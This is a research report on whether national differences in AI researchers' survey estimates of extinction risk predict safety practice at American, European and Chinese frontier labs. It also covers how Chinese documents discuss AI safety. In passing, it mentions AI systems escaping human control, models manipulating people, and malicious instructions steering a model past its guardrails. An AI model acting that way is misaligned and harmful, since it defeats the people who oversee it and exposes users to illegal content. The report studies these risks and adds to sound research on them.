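# Do national differences in researchers' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk predict lab safety practice?

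## The question, the labs and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The companies that build the most capable AI models also differ in how thoroughly they test those models for dangerous abilities, how tightly they restrict them and how much they disclose. Both differences run partly along national lines, but two findings together make it hard to believe the simplest explanation, that labs take more care where researchers worry more.

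For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and asked many of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3 for the twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, received 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received between 1.32 and 2.66. Labs therefore appear to be less careful in the region whose researchers are more worried.

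Neither finding is a clean comparison between countries. The survey result covers Asia, not just China, and a graduate of a Beijing university who now works at OpenAI in San Francisco counts as Asian in the survey, while her employer counts as American in the index. The grades also don't divide neatly by country. The American company xAI scored 0.65, below two of the three Chinese companies, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

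### The labs

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Four of the labs most relevant to this report are clearly American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*).

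Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, is harder to assign to a country because it has its headquarters in London but is owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. There is a case for calling it British if the opinion of the researchers around a lab matters most, but it is American if the power to overrule the lab's managers matters more. The choice affects any comparison of countries because DeepMind is one of the three highest scorers in the index, and without it Mistral would be the only European lab.

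The Beijing company Z.ai was known abroad as Zhipu AI until 2025, so older documents call it Zhipu. Its stock-exchange filings have used the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) includes a board proposal to change the company's English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. Its GLM models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and the company cannot later withdraw them. Alibaba, the Hangzhou e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models, and DeepSeek is a smaller company from the same city. Four other Chinese organisations come up less often and are not covered by the index: the start-ups Moonshot and MiniMax, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute.

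### The terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If an AI model helped someone design a virus that killed millions, that would be a catastrophe in this sense. Lawmakers have used the phrase for much smaller events. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that seriously injured sixty people could meet that definition but would be far less severe than the extinction that Grace and colleagues asked about. A lab that reports on "catastrophic risk" to comply with the law and a researcher who puts the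 risk of catastrophe at 10% may therefore be referring to quite different events.

A stated belief is what a person says about a risk in a survey, speech or document, which may differ from what they think. Examples include a researcher's survey answer that the risk is 10% and a chief executive's assurance that the company has the risk under control. The survey answer is better evidence of what the person thinks because it is anonymous, whereas the chief executive is speaking to investors, regulators and job applicants.

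Safety practice covers what a lab does to find, reduce and report the risks of its models, as distinct from what it promises. For example, a lab might let outside experts test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The timing of such tests matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its external testing finished only after a period of wide use inside the company, which was too late to address any risks that arose in that period. Safety investment is a narrower term for the staff, money and computing power that a lab gives to safety. The index's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams and found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI. A safety team is an input, and a lab can hire more safety researchers without changing how it releases its models.

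Many labs also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, covers the risk that a model manipulates people and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. Five of the nine companies in the index had published such a document by mid-2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The three Chinese companies and Mistral had not.

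A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a lab to keep. In the best-known example, the UK government announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed, among other things, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The signatories included Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Frameworks are also promises, and a promise counts as safety practice only once a lab acts on it.

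### Three senses of "predict"

The claim that national beliefs predict safety practice may mean that labs have higher safety scores in countries where researchers' median estimate of the risk is higher. The two findings above are weak evidence against this. They cover only three regions, and two of those, North America and Europe, have the same median of 5%, although their labs include both the best and the worst scorer in the index.

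Let *S* be a lab's safety score, *X* what a forecaster already knows about the lab (its size, its revenue, the laws that bind it) and *B* the median belief among researchers in its country. For the forecaster, *B* has predictive value if forecasts of *S* from *X* and *B* together have a smaller average error than forecasts from *X* alone. The relationship can run in either direction, so belief would still be a useful predictor if labs in more worried countries reliably did less. But *B* is the same for every lab in a country, so it cannot help distinguish Anthropic from xAI, which are both American and score two points apart. A forecaster who knows the country and how its other labs score will also gain little or nothing from learning *B*. National belief would be most useful for a country whose labs nobody has graded yet.

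The causal sense of "predict" is the most demanding. It means that if a country's researchers took the danger more seriously, and nothing else changed, its labs would do more about it. An association between belief and practice is poor evidence for this. A government alarmed by AI might both fund research on its dangers and regulate its labs, so belief and practice would rise together without either affecting the other. Practice could also influence belief, since a lab that tests its models for dangerous abilities sometimes finds them, which gives its staff new reason to worry. A lack of association doesn't rule out causation either. Belief could make Chinese labs more cautious while tighter budgets have a stronger opposite effect.

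Which sense of "predict" matters depends on how the answer will be used. An analyst guessing how a new lab will behave can use a forecast even if nobody can explain why it works. But someone who hopes to make labs safer by persuading researchers of the danger needs to know whether researchers' beliefs affect safety practice.

### The four premises

For belief to work as a cause, something has to connect a researcher's estimate to a lab's conduct, and outsiders have to be able to observe that conduct. The claim then rests on four premises:

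1. Researchers' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk differ between countries.
2. The people who decide in labs share the beliefs of their country's researchers.
3. Those who believe more in the risk do more about it.
4. What outsiders can see of a lab's practice reflects what it does.

If premises 2 and 3 were false, the causal claim would fail, but researchers' beliefs and lab safety practice could still be associated, for example if the law happened to be stricter where researchers worry more.

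**Do beliefs differ?** It would count against the first premise if surveys asked comparable researchers the same question and got similar answers everywhere, or if the gap depended on the wording. There is already some sign that it does. When Grace and colleagues asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes of advanced AI, with human extinction as the example, the median answer was 5% in every regional group. The gap might also come from Indian or Korean respondents rather than Chinese ones. Interviews hint at a difference in the opposite direction. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. However, researchers can doubt that scenario and still think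 AI could be catastrophic, and the interviewers call their international comparisons speculative.

**Do the people in charge share researchers' beliefs?** Surveys sample people who publish research, but founders, chief executives, boards, owners and sometimes officials decide what a lab does. Inferring their views from a national median risks the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals or single organisations from group averages. It would be evidence against the second premise if leaders' statements differed greatly from what their country's researchers say, or if two leaders in one country flatly disagreed, since they cannot both be close to the same median. Mistral looks like a case of the first kind. European researchers gave the same median as North American ones, yet the index describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing down frontier risk and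 at times dismissing it. One interviewee, a professor from China, called the country's AI companies "very application oriented" and said they "just want to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression of other people's motives, but if it is accurate, a survey of Chinese researchers could find a great deal of worry and still be little help in predicting how Chinese companies will act.

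A stronger belief in catastrophic risk might not lead to more safety work, as a rough calculation shows. A decision-maker who weighs only expected costs and benefits will adopt a safety measure if *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that probability the measure removes, *L* is the loss the decision-maker counts and *c* is the cost of the measure. Going from 5% to 10% doubles *p*, but *r* can vary by much more than a factor of two. The head of a lab that trails the frontier may think a catastrophe is quite likely but expect another lab's model to cause it, in which case *r* is close to zero for measures at their own lab. Another lab head may decide that the best protection is to reach powerful AI before less careful rivals, and spend the money on speed.

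The cases that count most against the third premise are therefore labs whose leaders say they are very worried but cut back on safety, and labs whose leaders express little worry but do a lot on safety because a law or a customer requires it. The index contains possible examples of both. Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, though their leaders have said they would support a conditional pause in frontier development. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the labs' own safety leadership.

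The graders worked mainly from public documents, and the institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive lab from a careless one. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. A lab that reports to a regulator but publishes little will look worse than it is, while one whose staff ignore its good written policies will look better. Scholars of organisations call this gap between formal policy and daily conduct decoupling.

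Evidence against the fourth premise has to come from staff who speak out, from accidents, or from outsiders' tests of the models, rather than from the lab's own account. The Chinese companies' grades suggest that outside tests can reveal what disclosure does not. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received an F for risk assessment, where the grade depends heavily on what a company discloses about its testing. For current harms, where the reviewers also had outside benchmark results, both received a C-, three steps above Meta's D-. Meta's record on child safety lowered its grade, so the comparison flatters the Chinese labs somewhat. Still, a ranking based only on disclosure would have missed this difference.

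## What surveys show about researchers' beliefs by country

Most of the evidence that researchers' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk differ between countries is a pair of median estimates of extinction risk, 10% for Asia and 5% for North America and Europe. Most other teams have not compared countries, and the few results from inside China suggest less concern there, despite the higher median for Asia.

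### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace and colleagues run their survey through AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The 2016 and 2022 waves covered researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 wave had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach everyone who had published in any of the six venues the previous year. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people, 15% of whom took part.

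People who already worry about AI may be more willing than others to answer a survey about its dangers. To limit this problem, the team mentioned only the future of AI progress in the invitation and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They decided to pay after a trial in which a paid group responded much more often than an unpaid one. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Open Philanthropy has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI one of its main concerns.

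Every respondent considered the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% between five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random:

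- 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.
- 661 people estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome.
- 655 people estimated the probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

The median was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the other two. Any extinction caused by a failure to control AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances, so the estimate for loss of control should be the same or lower, but it was twice as high. Chance may explain part of this, but differences in nationality or experience do not, because the groups were random. Changing a few words in a question can apparently shift the median as much as the difference between an Asian and a Western education.

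The median for "extremely bad" outcomes has been 5% in every published wave, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026, so the latest regional figures date from October 2023. Researchers in every region have seen much progress since then and may have changed their minds.

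### A gap that depends on the question

Grace and colleagues report Europe separately for the direct questions but group it with the rest of the world for the question about overall impact.

| Median probability | Asia | North America | Europe, or Europe and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Long-run impact "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Long-run impact "on balance bad" | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
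| Long-run impact "on balance good" | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Long-run impact "extremely good" | 15% | 10% | 10% |

A group with a median answer of 10% may be much less than twice as worried as a group with a median of 5%, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. A group's median stays at about 5% until half of its members say 10% or more, and then it jumps to about 10%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the smallest gap that could lie behind the two medians. Across the three direct questions, 46.5% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. About 39% of respondents had studied in Asia, judging by the question on when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, for which the team reports numbers by region. For the Asian median to be 10%, at least half of the Asian-educated group must have answered 10% or more. If exactly half did, the share *x* among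 everyone else follows from

0.39 × 50% + 0.61 × *x* = 46.5%,

which gives *x* ≈ 44%. The medians of 10% and 5% are therefore compatible with a difference of just six people in every hundred. They are also compatible with a much larger one, such as 60% against 38%.

Grace and colleagues don't report a significance test or how many people each regional median is based on. If the medians draw on all three questions, the margin of error would be about four points, so even a six-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. If they draw on only one, the samples are smaller and chance is harder to rule out.

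The same arithmetic may explain why the gap disappears on the question about overall impact. Only 38% of all respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%. If 42% of the Asian-educated group and 36% of the others did so, the groups would again differ by six points, but both medians would be 5%. The regions may therefore differ equally on both questions, with the difference appearing in the medians only when the overall split is close to even.

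It's also possible that the gap really does depend on the question. When respondents divide 100% between five outcomes, putting more on the good ones leaves less for the bad ones. Asian-educated respondents did put more on the good ones, but the direct questions don't require that trade-off. The direct questions also mention permanent disempowerment, which some people may find much more likely than extinction. The team has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could compare the full distributions to see which explanation is better.

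The regional difference in timing is more firmly established than the difference in extinction estimates, which has not yet been shown to recur across surveys. Respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, and in all three published waves they expected it significantly sooner than those educated in North America. Wording also affects these forecasts a great deal. The combined forecast put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when the team named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named the year and asked for a probability.

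The Asian-educated group expects very capable AI sooner and assigns higher probabilities to an extremely good outcome and, when asked directly, to extinction. They seem to expect AI to matter more, so "more worried" describes them poorly. Someone with those beliefs might want a lab to be more careful, but might equally want it to hurry.

### Where researchers studied and where they work

Where machine-learning researchers studied can be a poor guide to where they work. In a 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences that AI Impacts used in its early waves, and 524 (17%) responded. The team looked up where respondents had studied and where they worked. While 39% had taken their first degree in Asia, only 12% worked there, so more than two-thirds of the Asian-educated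 researchers must have been working elsewhere, even if everyone who worked in Asia had also studied there. In North America, 27% had taken their first degree and 54% worked.

If the 2023 respondents had similar careers, the 10% median mostly reflects the views of people who left Asia, many of them for the United States. It may be a better guide to the views of staff at American labs than at Chinese ones. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, so the proportions may have differed, but the regional medians are not broken down by place of work.

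People who had studied in China were also a minority of the Asian-educated group. Of the 98 Asian-educated people who answered Zhang and colleagues' question about their familiarity with AI safety research, 42 had studied in China. Very few respondents worked in China. Zhang and colleagues put two questions, on trust in the American and Chinese militaries, only to people doing research in one of those two countries, and 116 of the 126 answers came from the United States.

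Zhang and colleagues do at least separate respondents educated in China from those educated in the United States. Their results are mixed:

- Respondents rated how important it is, on a scale from 0 to 3, to make AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The average was 2.53 for the 23 people educated in China who answered and 2.19 for the 31 educated in the United States.
- On preventing critical failures of AI systems, such as a power cut lasting several days, the averages were almost identical, at 2.58 and 2.57.
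- Those educated in China said they were less familiar with AI safety research, with an average of 1.98 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.48.

The groups are so small that the difference on alignment could easily be due to chance, especially as the team asked about 13 issues. Overall, 68% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Asian-educated and American-educated respondents did not differ detectably on this question once the team had allowed for gender, workplace and other characteristics.

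Trust in technology companies to develop AI in the public interest differed more clearly, and was higher among respondents educated in China. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave Alibaba 1.31 and OpenAI 1.81, while those educated in the United States gave them 0.41 and 1.44. This matters for the link between belief and practice because researchers who think AI is dangerous but trust the companies building it have less reason to press them for more safety work.

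### Who answered and who did not

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes objections to the AI Impacts survey from several well-known researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted, and objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Other critics pointed to the funders' links with effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask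 about it.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey by Grace and colleagues left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply to the survey email. She was right, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average author. But this made little difference to the results. About 59% of the highly cited respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents.

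In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. These respondents seem unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, so their answers are good evidence against the suspicion that enthusiasts drive the results.

Most of these criticisms concern the overall level of the answers. A bias, such as a leading question that raises estimates, distorts a comparison between regions only if it affects one region more than another. This may have happened. AI Impacts thinks that people who studied in the United States are more likely to recognise the organisation and its interests, and recognition could attract supporters or put off sceptics like Dietterich. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

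Non-response is a particular concern for Asia. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In its FAQ, AI Impacts applies the same figure to people who *studied* in Asia and infers that a perfectly representative survey would have produced a higher overall risk estimate. That inference is reasonable, but a low response rate in a region biases the regional median only if non-respondents there hold different views from respondents. If the 84% refers to where people live, as the wording in the journal article suggests, the survey underrepresents the researchers most relevant to a comparison with Chinese labs.

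### Likely and worrying are different things

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a team at University College London (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) studied researchers' concerns quite differently and appeared to get a very different result. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since 2020 to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories.

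Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use was named most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). If catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human control, 3.4% is a little low as a measure of concern about it, because alignment and control (4.0%) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%) were separate categories. One answer could fall into as many as three categories, so the combined share is at most 8.4%, and some of the answers about alignment concerned present-day systems.

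A result of 3.4% doesn't contradict a median extinction estimate of 5%, because a person's greatest worry depends on how bad, near and solvable a problem seems as well as how likely it is, and on what else there is to worry about. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction at some point, but is certain that it will spread misinformation next year, could reasonably name misinformation as her greatest worry. She would then answer 10% in one survey and not be counted in the 3.4% in the other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still worry about it most because so much is at stake.

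Grace and colleagues asked a comparable question and found much the same order of concerns. Their respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh by the share of respondents expressing extreme concern. The two teams' respondents may therefore have had similar opinions, and most of the apparent conflict may come from differences in the questions.

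O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts, which ran the earlier survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that the O'Donovan team's methods were weaker in most relevant ways, citing a 4% response rate, no reported attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

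O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses in the analysis amount to 4.3% of the people invited. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the equivalent figures were 15% who answered any question and 14% who reached the last one. AI Impacts had higher rates on both measures and also checked who had not responded, so its criticism of O'Donovan and colleagues' sampling is fair. The objection to AI Impacts' questions is also fair, because small changes in wording changed the answers a lot.

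The AI Impacts questions are more useful for the first premise, because catastrophic risk is a matter of probability. But what people do probably depends more on their priorities. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% but worries mainly about misinformation is likely to ask her employer for better detection of fake content rather than tests of whether a model can escape human control. Surveys of probability may therefore overstate how much pressure researchers' beliefs put on labs.

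Of the 3,765 respondents to the London survey who named the country they worked in, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8%, or about 300 people, in China. The 2026 paper does not report the answers from China separately. The team checked only whether UK-based researchers differed markedly from the rest, and found that they did not.

A breakdown by country would be of limited use for existential risk. If 3.4% of the respondents in China gave that answer, that would be about ten people, and a few more or fewer would change the result greatly. The survey was also available only in English and went to people who had published in English. Such researchers are more likely to have studied abroad, to work with foreign colleagues and to have encountered English-language arguments about AI risk. Their views may not represent those of engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba, who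 can do their jobs without publishing.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Differences in exposure to those arguments could produce differences between countries even if researchers everywhere reasoned the same way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Similarly, Grace and colleagues found that the median extinction estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it, a difference almost as large as the one between Asia and the West.

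It is unclear whether reading about AI safety persuades people that the danger is real or people who already sense a danger read more about it. Researchers educated in China told Zhang and colleagues that they were less familiar with the field than their American colleagues were, so if reading does persuade, they should be less concerned. The regional medians for Asia instead show greater concern. Perhaps Chinese respondents gave lower estimates than other Asian respondents, or perhaps expecting advanced AI sooner raises concern more than knowing less about the arguments lowers it. The published regional figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

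The interviews that hinted at Chinese scepticism about an intelligence explosion don't resolve this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They counted only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies, so the lab researchers they interviewed had all worked for American-owned firms. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs. In a survey with many academics from one country and many lab employees from another, this difference could easily look like a national one.

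### Evidence from inside China

The largest set of answers from China that bears directly on extinction comes from students, not AI researchers. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students of any subject at Tsinghua and Peking Universities through online forums open only to current students. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and some of their graduates will work at Chinese labs.

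Most respondents were optimistic about AI. About 80% agreed that it would do more good than harm, and only 17% agreed that it could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. They ranked AI that does not share human aims last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But over 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed it.

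Here too, the answers depended on the wording of the question. When students ranked the risks of AI instead of the causes of extinction, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Someone may think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction but still consider extinction one of the worst things it could do.

The Chinese students look less unusual when compared with Americans. In a Rethink Priorities survey, American adults also ranked AI last among similar causes of extinction. But in a YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, compared with the 17% of Chinese students who saw a threat. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, who are perhaps the closest match in age and education. About 40% of them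 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 17%, because people can want to prioritise a risk they consider small.

Language and politics add further uncertainty. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese term for "frontier AI" instead. Questions about "safe" development are similarly hard to translate because *anquan*, the usual Chinese word for safety, also means security. Students had to give their IDs on the messaging service WeChat to receive a small payment, which may have made some of them less candid. Corvino and Li think this mainly affects the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the majority answers matched the government's position. The question of whether AI might destroy humanity was perhaps less sensitive in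 2024.

An earlier Chinese survey came closer to sampling AI researchers. The Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research organisation led by the scientist Zeng Yi, questioned students and scholars in AI-related fields. According to Corvino and Li, 76% thought that "strong AI", a term covering both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. This seems to conflict with the finding that Asian-educated authors expect high-level machine intelligence especially soon, although the definitions differ and students may know less than published authors. Even so, the contrast is another reason not to assume that people working in China think like people who studied in Asia and publish at international conferences.

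### How large the difference is

Researchers who studied in Asia probably give somewhat higher estimates of extinction risk than those who studied in North America or Europe, at least when asked directly. The gap in the share who put the risk at 10% or more may be as small as six percentage points, although it could be several times larger. If it is that small, where a researcher studied would hardly help predict their answer, because opinions vary far more within each region than between them.

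The evidence does not show whether AI researchers in China or the United States are more concerned about catastrophic risk. The Asian median and the importance that Chinese-educated researchers attach to alignment suggest more concern among the Chinese. The students' optimism, the lower familiarity with safety research and the interviews suggest less. None of these measures what AI researchers working in China believe about extinction. The best evidence would come from surveying researchers in China in Chinese, including staff at the main labs, and asking their American counterparts the same questions.

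The first premise therefore has some support when researchers are grouped by the region where they were educated, but very little when they are grouped by the country where they work. A calculation can still use the medians of 10% and 5% as stand-ins for national beliefs, but this assumes that they reflect Chinese and American opinion, and the actual difference could run in the opposite direction.

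## How AI risk is discussed in Chinese

There is little good survey data from China, so people usually judge Chinese concern about catastrophic risk by what scientists, officials and state institutes say in public. Since 2024, many of them have said that AI could escape human control. Their statements are hard to interpret because the usual Chinese term for safety has several other meanings, and because most of the speakers work for the state or depend on its approval.

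### One word for several dangers

*Anquan* (安全) covers both freedom from accidents and protection from threats. Writers can narrow it by adding another word, as in network *anquan* (cybersecurity) and national *anquan* (national security), but "AI *anquan*" does not specify which kind of danger is meant.

The range is visible within a single document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is a national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and AI regulator. On the cover, the committee translated *anquan* as "safety" in the document's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in its own name. Inside, its authors used the word for at least three different dangers:

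- In a passage on content control, they warned that malicious instructions can lead a model past its "*anquan* guardrails" (安全护栏) and make it produce illegal information.
- In a passage on cybersecurity, they warned that traditional network *anquan* defences, which rely on fixed rules and known samples, may fail against automated attacks that adapt.
- In a passage on loss of control, they wrote that AI's secondary *anquan* risks (衍生安全风险) may even include its escape from human control.

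In a chapter officially titled "Inherent safety risks of AI" in English, the document also lists the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off chips and software. Few English speakers would call a chip embargo a safety risk or consider it inherent in AI.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice affects how worried the Chinese authors seem. TC260 called the 2025 version of the document a "Safety" framework in English, while CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) used "Security" for the same text. "Safety" suggests accidents and runaway AI, while "security" suggests hackers and spies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, writes "safety/security", which is accurate but doesn't tell the reader which is meant.

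*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is a better search term, although it is ambiguous too. In a passage of Framework 3.0 on robots in warehouses and traffic, it refers to one machine malfunctioning and setting off a chain of accidents. "Controllable" is vaguer still. A 2025 essay on national security used the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, interpreted the slogan in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. That may be right, but the slogan could equally describe a technology that its operators, or the state, can manage.

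### Who speaks, and to whom

Some of the best-known Chinese warnings about AI had foreign audiences. Zeng Yi of the Center for Long-term AI and the diplomat Zhang Jun addressed a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023. According to AI Safety in China, they hoped for international action to reduce the risks, for example by ensuring human control. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in the journal *Science* in May 2024, went further, warning that humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI systems and that this could end in extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy, wrote it with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others.

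Other statements were made to mixed Chinese and foreign audiences, often at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed there in 2024 that safety should advance in step with capability, a principle he called the 45-degree law. His proposal set a priority and did not estimate the risk. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou and Xue both spoke at Concordia AI's forum at the 2026 conference, where the topics included recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

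China's top politicians have also spoken about AI risk at international conferences. Ding Xuexiang, one of the country's seven highest officials, warned of unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025 (AI Safety in China, 2025). Premier Li Qiang argued at the Shanghai conference that July that humanity should always control AI (AI Safety in China, *Special Edition*). A year later, President Xi Jinping told the same conference that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). These are the most senior endorsements of human control so far, but endorsing the goal doesn't show how likely the speakers think failure is.

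Concern about catastrophic AI risk also appears in Chinese writing for Chinese readers, so it is not expressed only for foreign audiences. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay in an academic journal calling for a comprehensive AI law. According to AI Safety in China, he cited scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and proposed letting the State Council, China's central government, suspend the development or use of specific high-risk systems. He also acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether such a law is needed.

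Zeng's audience has become more domestic too. In November 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese event that the CAC organises. Around 40 experts contributed. They wrote that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments and withdrawing models. But Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion.

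Security officials writing for a domestic audience tend to discuss other dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in a CAC magazine in September 2026. China Daily's account, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), covers political rumours, cyberattacks, foreign espionage, data leaks and the use of algorithms in war, but not AI escaping human control. Chen wrote that hostile forces using generative AI threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security".

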